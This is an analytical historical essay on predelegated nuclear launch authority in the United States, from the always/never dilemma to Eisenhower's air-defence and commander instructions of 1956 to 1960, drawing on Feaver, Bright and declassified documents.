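# Predelegation of Nuclear Launch Authority and the Always/Never Dilemma

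## The always/never dilemma and the ways to keep command alive

Predelegation of nuclear launch authority is advance permission from a head of government for named subordinates to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The United States adopted it in the 1950s, as the growing Soviet arsenal raised the prospect of a surprise attack that would kill the president before he could order a reply. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) reports that up to seven three- and four-star American commanders held authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Washington reportedly planned to revoke at least some of that authority in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any of it survives.

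American nuclear forces wait for an order from one person, and predelegation addresses the danger that an enemy could kill that person first. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered an attack that came while the president was in Washington. The board concluded, in a passage that Feaver and Geers quote, that he could command the forces until the attack killed him, or he could try to escape and survive, "but not both".

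A decapitation attack kills the leaders who could order retaliation, or cuts them off from their forces. It requires a far smaller attack than destroying the arsenal would. A Cold War analysis from the National Academies explained that individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack in fairly substantial numbers, but the military organisations that manage them would not. A small fraction of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to destroy those organisations.

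Authority is the right to order nuclear use, and capability is the physical means to carry it out, such as weapons, codes and crews. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) points out that in most if not all nuclear-armed states, authority sits at a much higher level than capability. A submarine crew may have working missiles but no right to fire them, while a president who can't reach the forces has no means of carrying out a launch order. Predelegation gives authority to people at lower levels who have the capability or can get it. They can't use that authority if they lack the codes.

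### The dilemma and its third demand

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, analysed what he called the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. He restated it for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017. His statement, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), argues that an adversary who believes a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike first, and early in a crisis. Deterrence therefore requires that the weapons always be available, even after a devastating attack. But a single detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation, so the weapons must never be used by accident or without proper authority.

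Measures on the "always" side, called positive control, ensure that a valid order arrives and that crews carry it out. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything necessary to commit the weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. Negative control covers the "never" side. Sensors inside a warhead block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the spin, gravity and altitude changes of a real flight. Authentication procedures let a crew check that an order comes from the top of the chain of command.

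The two kinds of control conflict. A coded lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew whose code never arrives. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails impotent. A fault leaves the weapons unused in both cases, but in the second the country needed them. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 is nuclear command, control and communications), Narang (2019) describes the opposite design, a force that fails deadly, in which whoever holds the weapons can still use them if the centre falls silent. Predelegation moves a force towards this design. According to Feaver, spreading authority and capability to lower echelons may spoil an enemy's plan for a first strike, but it raises the risk of unauthorised use, or of use by someone "confused in the fog of battle".

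Strategists recognized the trade-off long before it had a name. Narang and Sagan (2022) recall in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 paper "The Delicate Balance of Terror" called for alert, dispersed and mobile forces that could survive a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter conceded that these measures would also increase the risk of an unintended war. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The commands had to be ready every hour of the year to destroy an enormous range of Soviet targets, even after a catastrophic attack, and never have a serious accident. Sagan judged that they were less successful than people knew at the time, but more successful than anyone should reasonably have expected. The blogger Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never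 dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Feaver concludes that the right balance shifts with technology and the adversary, so no government can settle the matter permanently.

Feaver and Geers argue that American leaders faced a trilemma, because they also wanted nuclear weapons under far stricter civilian control than conventional arms. This third demand is distinct from "never". If a general uses a nuclear weapon exactly as the president's standing instructions allow, and the weapon works, both "always" and "never" are satisfied, even though no elected official took part in the decision on the day. Civilian control can also make "always" harder to achieve. If civilians keep the warheads in their own custody, as they did in the United States in the late 1940s, the armed forces must collect their weapons before they can answer an attack.

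### Assertive and delegative control

Every nuclear state's command system strikes some balance among these demands. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver, in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe two ideal types. Under assertive control, central political leaders keep both the decision to use the weapons and physical control of them. This guards against accidents and rogue use but makes the forces slower to respond and easier for an enemy to paralyse. Under delegative control, lower commanders hold the weapons and have some discretion over their use, which makes the arsenal harder to disable but easier to misuse.

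American policy has swung between assertive and delegative control. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* dates assertive control from the Atomic Energy Act in the mid-1940s and says it was breached between 1950 and 1952. Delegative control followed from 1953 to 1958, and assertive control revived from 1959 to 1962. This last period overlaps with Eisenhower's written instructions to his senior commanders. Because the book follows the custody of weapons, the overlap suggests that custody and legal permission can move in opposite directions.

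A two-way classification also obscures timing. Political leaders do not deliver nuclear weapons themselves, so every state must at some point give the people who do the ability to use them. Arceneaux and Feaver sort states by when this happens. Delegative states do it in peacetime, and assertive states wait until late in a war. A middle group, with what they call conditional control, holds the weapons tightly in peacetime and releases them early in a crisis.

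They see particular dangers in that early release. An adversary may interpret the preparations as an attack. The military gains influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders may want to calm things down, and the handover comes when everyone is short of reliable information. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that such systems can lead to nuclear use even if neither side has crossed an established red line.

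Narang defines delegation as ceding the ability to use nuclear weapons, regardless of who has the authority. By that definition, the United States delegated in peacetime during the Cold War because its submarine crews could physically fire their missiles after losing contact with Washington. Predelegation in the strict sense also requires the president to have given someone permission to use the weapons. Written permission can stay in a safe for years without any visible change in the forces, so it avoids the alarming scramble of a handover during a crisis. However, the person who holds it still needs usable weapons nearby.

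### Remedies for a lost president

A government that fears decapitation has at least four alternatives to giving its generals advance permission to launch. They differ mostly in whom the country must trust.

Constitutional succession replaces the president with another civilian and gives no military officer new power. Under the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the president's powers pass to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the members of the cabinet in the order in which Congress created their departments. The weakness of succession is speed, because a nuclear attack could kill most of these people or put them out of contact within minutes. Feaver and Geers also doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, similarly complained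 in 1981 that the potential successors, apart from the secretaries of state and defense, knew almost nothing about nuclear command. A successor also has to learn that they are now president and then convince the forces of it.

Devolution of command follows the military chain instead. The secretary of defense replaces the president as commander in chief, followed by the next-highest-ranking officer, and so on through the survivors. This should reach a living and competent person sooner. Feaver and Geers think the arrangement is legally and politically weak, because civilian leaders would be unlikely to agree to cede so much power automatically and the Supreme Court might not uphold it. They also expect that the person actually in command would soon differ from the lawful successor. If communications came back and failed again, several people might each believe that they held the president's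 powers, which Feaver and Geers call the problem of "multiple presidents". Devolution need not pass directly to a general, however. Lewis and Tertrais found that some states have procedures that give launch authority to another institution, such as a government minister, when events move too fast for the constitutional succession.

Hardened communications would serve all three demands. If the link between a civilian leader and the forces cannot break, nobody needs to trust a general with standing permission to launch. But American communications were deeply vulnerable to nuclear attack from 1950 to 1981, despite the services' countermeasures. The historians of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, reached this conclusion in a top secret study described by the National Security Archive. President Reagan then made these communications the top priority of the nuclear programme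 and raised their funding by 47 percent, according to President and the Bomb's *A Historical Study of Strategic Connectivity*, but the historians still saw much room for improvement.

Feaver and Geers think a network that could withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build one at all. That is a reason not to rely on hardening alone, but hardening is still worthwhile, and Feaver told the senators that systems that give a president more time to decide are among the wisest investments available. Even a perfect network would still need a surviving leader with the authority to order a launch.

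The remaining alternative is launch on warning, in which the president orders retaliation after sensors report incoming missiles but before the missiles land. He makes the decision himself, so no subordinate needs special authority. The Hudson Institute notes that both the United States and Russia maintain forces capable of such a launch. The risk is that a false alarm could lead to a launch, which Feaver's "never" does not quite cover. His term rules out accidental and unauthorised use, and a launch on a false warning would be neither in the ordinary sense, because the president would have given a valid order in response to an attack that was not happening.

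Borning (1987) recounts one such warning. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber and missile force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, the command responsible for warning of an attack on North America, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then indicated land-based Soviet missiles, and soon a display in the Pentagon showed submarine launches as well. The duty controller ordered all alert crews to move, but there was no attack.

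The Hudson Institute borrows Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls" for the difficulty of learning from such a false alarm. People caught the error, which may mean that the checks work, or that such errors come too close to causing a launch. Either way, predelegation helps, because a president who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to act on a warning that may be false.

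| Remedy | Effect on "always" | Effect on "never" | Effect on civilian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional succession | Weak: successors may be dead, unaware or unprepared | Creates no new military holders of authority, but may leave doubt about who is president | Full, if a successor survives |
| Devolution of military command | Stronger: command passes quickly to a survivor | Weaker: rival commanders may each claim it | Ends once the civilians in the chain are gone |
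| Hardened communications | Stronger, up to the attack that the network can withstand | Neutral or better: crews can check orders | Full, if a civilian leader survives |
| Launch on warning | Strong, if the warning arrives and reaches the president in time | Exposed to false alarms | Full in form, with only minutes for thought |
| Predelegation | Strong: needs no contact with the leadership | Weaker: depends on the holder's integrity | The president sets the terms, and an officer decides on the day |

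A government can combine these remedies, and predelegation makes the most sense as a last resort, when nobody can reach the president or any successor.

### The case for predelegation, and the objections

Feaver and Geers prefer predelegation to both succession and devolution, and much of their case is legal. An officer who inherits command by devolution claims the president's powers, whereas an officer with predelegated authority carries out an instruction the president has already given. That instruction takes the place of the order the president would presumably have issued, so acting on it is lawful and formal authority stays with elected leaders.

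Much depends on "presumably" here, because the president signs in peacetime, without knowing what the actual attack will be. Feaver and Geers admit the difficulty of choosing a response to scenarios "that can only dimly be imagined". They also accept that legal continuity may conceal a rapid loss of practical control to the military once an attack begins, with almost automatic retaliation. They compare this to the interlocking mobilisations of 1914, though they note that newer historical work casts doubt on how automatic those were. Even the legal form was incomplete, because presidential delegations of authority should appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and the nuclear ones never did.

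A defender can answer the worry about unforeseen events by noting that the president may make the permission as narrow or as broad as he likes. He could limit it to one type of weapon or one kind of attack. But this flexibility does not make the conditions easier to write, because narrow ones may not cover the attack that comes and broad ones leave the officer to make policy. The president must also decide how far down the chain of command the authority should go.

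Officers and politicians may also read the same words differently. A commander may want to fire to save his forces, even over allied territory, while a civilian would accept their loss to keep the war from spreading. Careful wording also does not protect against a holder of launch authority who treats preparations for an attack as the attack itself. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground".

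Feaver and Geers also call predelegation simple to implement and, compared with a hardened network, "essentially free". It is in financial terms, but its main drawback is the power it gives the commander. The permission is for a day when every link to the leadership has failed, so it cannot depend on a lock whose code comes from Washington. The commander must therefore have everything needed to issue a legitimate launch order, and could use it to make an illegitimate order look genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers consider the risk tolerable provided that commanders act with "complete integrity". They add that the nuclear establishment spends heavily to ensure this integrity, but that the risk is still not negligible.

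This is the most serious objection, because it follows from the purpose of the arrangement and no redesign can remove it. The counterargument is that strict central control also relies on people. Feaver told the Senate that past reviews of the command system found faults in rules and human behaviour more often than in equipment. He described a "paradox of control": the harder leaders try to restrict subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to invent workarounds that leaders may not know about or understand. Feaver and Geers report that LeMay came to believe he had authority to act on his own. A president who refuses to predelegate may therefore end up with informal delegation on terms he did not choose. Written permission at least lets him set the terms, as long as he and his successors remember what it contains and the officers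 understand it as they do.

Relying on a person also has a benefit, because a general who has permission to fire can still doubt the report in front of him and wait. Feaver testified that engineers have been able for decades to build a fully automated launch system, and that every generation of strategic leaders has considered the idea extremely foolhardy. In his view, people add risks but also create chances to reduce them.

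Predelegation is reversible, at least in principle. When communications return, the president or a successor takes back command, and no rival commander in chief has to step down. Feaver and Geers acknowledge that this would be hard to manage in a fast-moving crisis. The officer would have to confirm that the caller was the lawful president, possibly someone he had never heard of, and missiles already in flight could not be recalled. Predelegation thus has a milder form of the "multiple presidents" problem that Feaver and Geers raise as an objection to devolution.

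The benefit of taking these risks depends partly on what the enemy knows. Soviet planners had less reason to try to kill the president if they believed that doing so would not prevent retaliation, so predelegation helped deter an attack in peacetime. If they did not know about it, it would help only after deterrence had failed, even though the risk of misuse was constant. But an enemy who learns the details can look for ways to defeat the system. A government therefore wants its adversary to suspect that predelegation exists without learning how it works, and it cannot easily check whether it has achieved this.

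The case for predelegation is strongest for defensive weapons. A nuclear-tipped missile meant to shoot down bombers must be fired within a very short time, so a delay in reaching the president could make it worthless. Feaver and Geers add that such weapons would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, where an unauthorised shot would put less pressure on the Soviet Union to escalate than a warhead on Soviet soil. American presidents also first predelegated nuclear authority for air defence.

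## The first delegation: nuclear air defence, 1955 to 1962

In the early 1950s American planners expected a Soviet nuclear attack to arrive by bomber. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era*, the historian Christopher Bright explained why this worried them. The newest bombers flew too high and too fast for the country's anti-aircraft guns and fighter interceptors to stop a large raid. Even if a bomber was shot down, its bomb might still explode on impact.

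The Army and the Air Force each set out to build a better anti-aircraft missile, the Nike-Hercules and the BOMARC respectively. Both services at first planned to use conventional warheads, but studies showed that these would have limited success at best (Pach, Call and colleagues, 2012, discussing Bright's book in *Roundtable Review*). The main problem was accuracy, because a conventional warhead has to explode close to a bomber to destroy it, and the missiles of the time could not reliably get close enough.

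A nuclear warhead could miss a bomber by a wide margin and still destroy it. When the Pentagon announced the new weapons in February 1957, Time reported that a single burst could make two to five cubic miles of sky lethal to a bomber. Supporters also expected the explosion to destroy the bombs on board, whereas a conventional hit might scatter their nuclear material over the crash site. Interceptor jets carried the first of these weapons, the Genie rocket, from January 1957. The Nike-Hercules followed in 1958.

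Nuclear warheads made up for poor aim, but until then any use of a nuclear weapon had needed the president's explicit approval. The defenders would have only a short time between detecting the bombers and having to fire. The president's answer could therefore come too late even if he was unharmed and in touch with the Pentagon, which made the problem slightly different from decapitation.

### The Killian panel and the authorisation of April 1956

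In August 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how technology could improve American offensive forces, intelligence and continental defence. Killian's Technological Capabilities Panel reported in February 1955. It wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament against bombers, and it wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of Bright's documents, includes the report's pages on air defence.

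The panel argued for advance authority so that defenders could engage the bombers as soon as the warning system identified them, while they were still far from their targets. It thought the period after detection would be so brief and hectic that obtaining permission in time to react would be difficult, if not impossible.

The panel dismissed the danger to people on the ground because the warheads had a low yield and would explode at high altitude. Even if the defenders fired every one of them, the panel said, the total yield would be about that of a single strategic weapon, and the added radioactivity would be "of no consequence at all". The panel was forecasting the effects of an arsenal that did not yet exist, but Eisenhower's science advisers later supported its point about altitude. They held that global fallout came from explosions near the ground, which pull irradiated debris into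 the stratosphere. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed the opposite in 1958, but Benjamin Greene, one of the historians in the roundtable, is unsure whether Strauss believed it or wanted a reason to go on testing.

The panel's support for nuclear air defence was not fully independent. Robert Sprague, a Massachusetts industrialist who advised the National Security Council, had recommended nuclear air defence weapons in 1954. He then sat on the panel and, by Bright's account in Pach and colleagues, made sure it repeated the recommendation.

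According to the record of the National Security Council (1955), on 4 August the council accepted the panel's advice to make nuclear warheads the major armament for air defence and, with qualifications, to hold talks with Canada about using them over Canadian territory. It rejected a proposal to give Nike batteries, whose missiles then carried conventional warheads, standing permission to fire at any plane above a certain altitude. The Pentagon had objected to the proposal, and the panel accepted the objection. Eight months after this refusal, Eisenhower gave the military advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

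The legal groundwork came in between. The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* reproduces a policy statement of 15 March 1956, which reserved nuclear use to the president. After a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs, Eisenhower approved an extra sentence under which he would also decide on any authorisation "given in advance". On 18 April he signed the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense", the first American predelegation. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* dates his approval to 19 April.)

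The Joint Chiefs' memorandum links the authorisation to a 1952 policy on intercepting hostile aircraft, and says that the military put the authority into effect through revised procedures dated 7 December 1956, a few weeks before the Genie entered service. According to Bright, the authority could be used only if the approaching planes appeared "manifestly hostile in intent" and more senior officials were out of reach. Greene adds that it covered only weapons that would not cross Canadian airspace.

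David Snead, another historian in the roundtable, describes a looser rule, under which commanders could fire if any Soviet military aircraft entered American airspace without permission. The two descriptions may come from different parts of the same rules, but they could lead to different decisions. For example, Snead's version would let commanders fire on a single Soviet military plane that had strayed off course, which Bright's might well not allow.

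Historians also give different impressions of how far down the authority went. According to the Wilson Center, the Killian panel wanted commanders of air defence installations to be able to fire on their own authority if they had "unambiguous" evidence of a Soviet attack, and the government later adopted the proposal. If so, this permission reached well below the handful of senior commanders who received Eisenhower's wider instructions a few years later. Bright, in his reply to the reviewers, refers only to "subordinate military commanders". At about the same time, Eisenhower moved custody of nuclear weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed services, which gave these officers the means to act.

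### Thousands of weapons and one candid general

The American arsenal grew from 841 nuclear weapons when Eisenhower took office in 1953 to 18,686 when he left in 1961. According to Bright, as many as a fifth of the weapons in 1961, or about 3,700, were for air defence. The exact number was still secret when his book appeared in 2010.

The Air Force put Genies in 20 states, first near cities and later around its bomber bases. The Army built more than 120 Nike-Hercules sites in 25 states, including one on the Chicago lakefront. *Continental Defense in the Eisenhower Era* (Norris, 2010), a talk on Bright's book, lists Nike-Hercules missiles in South Korea and with Greek, Italian, Dutch and Belgian forces, and Genies and BOMARCs in Canada.

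The air-defence weapons soon lost most of their purpose because the Soviet Union turned from bombers to intercontinental missiles, which these weapons could not stop. The Air Force began to withdraw the BOMARC in 1964, and the Army closed most of its Nike-Hercules sites by 1974. The last Genies stayed in service until 1986.

The public knew about these weapons, but the government wanted to hide who could fire them. In July 1957 five Air Force officers volunteered to stand in summer uniform under a Genie that exploded 18,000 feet above the Nevada desert, and newspapers and magazines covered the test widely and approvingly. Bright found very little opposition to the weapons, even in the young anti-nuclear movement.

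That secret lasted less than a year and a half. In September 1957 *U.S. News and World Report* asked General Earle Partridge, the head of the Continental Air Defense Command, whether he needed the president's permission to use an atomic rocket. He said yes, but then explained that the president had already approved the use of any weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He said he would not have to wire Washington, though his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

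Partridge's description is hard to reconcile with the condition that Bright reports. Under that condition, an officer on the phone to his superiors would have had to ask for permission, because he could reach them. Partridge may have been speaking loosely to a magazine, but he was the commander responsible for the weapons, and he described a broader permission than the president appears to have given.

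Few people noticed the interview until October 1958, when Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* cited it in a report that air defence commanders could fire nuclear weapons without Eisenhower's specific approval. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, demanded an explanation. According to the National Security Archive, he learned that the Pentagon had cleared the original article and that Partridge's command had since used it to brief other journalists.

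Quarles pointed out that the command had received a message a month earlier withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. Partridge replied that he had disregarded it because the wording left it unclear whether it applied to him. Quarles passed Partridge's apology on to Eisenhower and expressed some sympathy for the general's confusion. The Pentagon issued clearer rules on what officers could say in public.

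In this dispute, which was only about publicity, Partridge decided that an ambiguous restriction from above did not bind him. An officer with predelegated authority could read an ambiguous limit on firing the same way, with much worse consequences.

The silence the Pentagon wanted would also have withheld a useful warning, because Partridge had in effect told Soviet planners not to count on American defenders waiting for the president's approval.

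### Bombers from Cuba, October 1962

Eisenhower's air defence plans did not cover bombers coming from the south. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet IL-28 bombers in Cuba could reach the southeastern United States, and Florida had no anti-aircraft missiles. On 24 October 1962 General John Gerhart, the commander of NORAD, ordered a mobile Nike-Hercules battalion to travel by train from Texas to the Miami area.

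The rules of engagement for Florida allowed only high-explosive weapons. On 27 October Gerhart objected in a message to the Joint Chiefs. If Soviet bombers came from Cuba, he wrote, it would be "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability". He reminded the chiefs that his command already had authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, and he asked whether the Atlantic commander's war plan had changed that authority. He also warned that Nike-Hercules units in most places had no high-explosive warheads.

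The chiefs replied that air defence around Florida was to remain non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack, in which case nuclear weapons could be used against hostile aircraft. Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, an Army officer in the chiefs' war room, then asked his staff whether Nike-Hercules sites across the country really had so few conventional warheads. They told him this was mostly true. Thirty-four sites had two each, or 68 in all.

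The battalion bound for Florida could follow the chiefs' order because all 72 of its missiles carried high explosive. Most other Nike-Hercules batteries could have fired only a few conventional missiles at most, and many could have fired none. If bombers had flown beyond Florida, those crews would have had to choose between firing a nuclear weapon and not firing. Bright concludes that senior defence officials wanted a limited, conventional response without realising how completely their plans and deployments depended on nuclear weapons.

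The formal chain of command worked well here. Gerhart asked about the limits of his authority before he had any reason to use it, and his superiors were able to narrow it because the telephones and cables still worked and no bombers had taken off. But the officials who set the new limit did not know which warheads were at their own missile sites. Advance permission had probably influenced what the sites held, since a service that expects to be allowed to use nuclear warheads has less reason to pay for conventional ones. A president or his advisers can withdraw permission within an hour, faster than anyone could replace the warheads at a hundred sites.

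### Whether defensive delegation is safer

Greene notes that officials in the administration disagreed strongly about predelegation, but that this decision was less controversial because these weapons were defensive. Feaver and Geers likewise think that a mistaken defensive shot might do less harm than an offensive one. A Nike-Hercules near Chicago could not hit the Soviet Union, so a commander who misused one could not directly start a nuclear war.

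Bright is more pessimistic, suggesting that air defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal because they were so widely deployed and because the advance permission could have led to their inadvertent use in a crisis. The weapons stayed in service for almost thirty years, and no commander ever fired one at an aircraft in earnest.

The two positions differ partly because Feaver and Geers are mainly concerned with how bad a mistaken shot would be, while Bright is mainly concerned with how likely one was. Weapons that do less harm per misuse than an intercontinental missile can still add more to the overall risk if there are thousands of them and many people can fire them.

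The shortage of time is the best reason for letting an officer fire without asking, but it also leaves him little time to find out whether the planes on his radar are hostile. Identifying them would be hardest in a crisis, when crews expect an attack and have their weapons ready. According to Norris, during the worldwide alert of October 1973 a colleague in the Army Reserve was called to his site north of Baltimore, where the doors opened and the Nike-Hercules missiles rose to the vertical.

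The effects of a mistake might also spread beyond the United States. Other commanders might take a nuclear explosion over American territory for a Soviet bomb, especially if communications were poor, so a defensive error could make an offensive response more likely. This weakens but does not refute the claim that defensive use creates less pressure to escalate.

Allied airspace also raised problems. Feaver and Geers report that in June 1958 Eisenhower, discussing the delegation of air defence weapons, spoke of the weakness of coalitions and said that "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control". A few weeks later he stopped a plan to test-fire Genies and Nike-Hercules missiles over the Gulf of Mexico, after his secretary of state had consulted Cuba and Mexico and advised moving the tests to the Pacific. The Gulf site was 25 nautical miles from the nearest populated area. In wartime,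 not firing would have meant Soviet bombs on American cities, so he had good reason to judge wartime use differently from a test. Still, neighbouring governments plainly considered a defensive nuclear explosion their concern too.

The short time available could also be a reason to loosen control over the weapons themselves. In October 1959 officials prepared a memorandum for Eisenhower in the names of the secretary of defense and Secretary of State Christian Herter. *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (1959) proposed Genies for British interceptors. The United States could keep the warheads for British bombers and missiles until the president released them. Interceptors might have to take off too quickly for that, so American personnel would have to give up some physical control of the Genies.

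The proposal put other checks in its place. The weapons would remain in American custody on the ground, and British pilots could carry them in flight only during an alert that the US commander in Europe had confirmed. They could fire only at a target that the Royal Air Force had declared hostile, and only after the American commander or his representative had confirmed the declaration. These precautions are sensible, but each confirmation takes some of the time the arrangement was supposed to save.

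On balance, the case for predelegation was stronger for defensive use than for offensive use, and Eisenhower had reason to begin with defence. The case was strongest for a few weapons in remote places, with a clear test of hostility and a conventional alternative available. By 1962, however, the United States had thousands of weapons near its cities and few conventional warheads for its main anti-aircraft missile. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower soon went beyond defence and came to support advance permission for nuclear retaliation as well.

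## Eisenhower's instructions to senior commanders

The air-defence authority of April 1956 covered weapons that would explode over the United States and its coastal waters. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" was the military word for use). James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, analysed its terms the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. According to Lay, the 1957 authorization also covered defence of the United States against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad and in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

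The authorisation would take effect only after the Pentagon had drafted detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved the result. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, dates the first approval to January 1959, with revisions until May 1960. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates it to late 1959. The two dates probably refer to different documents. A general text, the "Instructions for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons", carries dates from 28 January 1959 to 12 May 1960. The Joint Chiefs turned it into a separate order for each commander, and the National Security Archive dates the surviving copies of those orders to about December 1959.

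### Who could act, and after what kind of attack

The authority went to the heads of the largest American commands, including Strategic Air Command (SAC), the European Command and the Atlantic Command. The orders called them "Authorizing Commanders". One civilian, the secretary of defense, could also order retaliation if the United States had suffered a nuclear attack and he could not reach the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

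Burr describes four kinds of attack that could bring the permission into play:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack on a "major U.S. force" by missiles or aircraft, including strafing (gunfire from low-flying planes)
- a "major assault" by Soviet or Chinese forces in an area abroad where major American forces were stationed
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

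Only the last of these required the enemy to have already used a nuclear weapon. The submarine case implied that one was on its way, but an attack on American forces overseas could be entirely conventional. Burr gives the example of Warsaw Pact armies suddenly entering West Germany and overwhelming the American troops there with tanks and artillery. The head of the European Command could then have used nuclear weapons first, on his own authority.

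The drafters tried to exclude border clashes and other small incidents. Wellerstein (2020) reports in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* that a February 1957 draft ruled out using nuclear weapons for defence "against minor attack" or after attacks on minor forces. The later text required that the enemy be attacking major forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". According to Lay, the draft he reviewed similarly defined "attack" as an assault large enough to pose "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country's security or to major American forces.

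These tests depended on scale and intention, which a commander would have to judge in the first minutes of a battle. Scale is hard to see that early because a large offensive and a local probe may look alike, and an enemy's intention is even harder to see. Under the word "evident", the commander had to be sure of that intention, but nobody else would be there to check whether he was.

### What the commander had to establish first

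A commander could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place. The Joint Chiefs put this condition near the top of their order to the head of SAC. The State Department's version of the order, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, has many deletions.

A commander could meet the condition even if the president was alive and reachable, provided the answer would come too late. The February 1957 draft had been more explicit, allowing a commander to act either when he was unable to obtain a decision or when time did not permit one "in the judgment of the operational commander". The sentence in the SAC order dropped the reference to his judgment and added the word "clearly". That set a higher standard, though in practice the same officer would decide whether he had met it.

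The rule for retaliating against an attack on the United States was stricter. Even when the matter was urgent, the president would give the order himself unless immediate communication between him and the responsible Defense Department officials had become impossible. The Joint Chiefs justified this by assuming that he would know about as much as the Pentagon did about the attack and who had launched it.

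The SAC order then dealt with a case in which communication with the president had failed, the SAC commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs either, and procedures approved by the president had confirmed that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred". Censors removed the text describing what he could do next. The visible text and the secretary of defense's role suggest that the decision would pass from the president to the Pentagon, and to the commander only if he could not reach the Pentagon.

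During the drafting, Eisenhower insisted that it be "very clear" that the commander "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred on the continental United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to the Atlantic commander told him to identify every possible means of communication in advance and to use all available means to find out whether an attack had happened. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. Allowing him to assume an attack is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's insistence that the commander know of one.

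The rule was meant as a restraint, and it did stop a commander from acting because a single line had failed. But it also made silence evidence of a nuclear attack. This was probably unavoidable for an officer at sea or overseas, since a successful attack on Washington and the main headquarters might leave nobody to report it. Sabotage or technical failure can also cause silence, however, so an inference from silence is less certain than the knowledge Eisenhower wanted. The rule's safety therefore depended on the number and variety of links the commander could try.

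Each commander had to treat the authority as temporary, lasting only until he could again communicate with the president or a lawful substitute. The Joint Chiefs also instructed the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his "manned retaliatory forces" that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A president who regained contact before then might therefore still have been able to stop the bombers.

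### What he could hit

The clearest account of the limits on targets is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), in which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, described the rules to President Johnson on 23 September. It covers a version of the rules that Johnson had approved that March, but the National Security Archive considers that version essentially the same as Eisenhower's.

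| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea only |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea only |
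| Major assault on major US forces at sea or in foreign territory | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |

A commander could fire on bombers or a submarine with little consultation, but had to try hard to reach the president before destroying cities. Bundy attributed this difference to Eisenhower's belief that the decision to use a nuclear weapon was "a very much less serious matter" when the weapon would hit only military forces.

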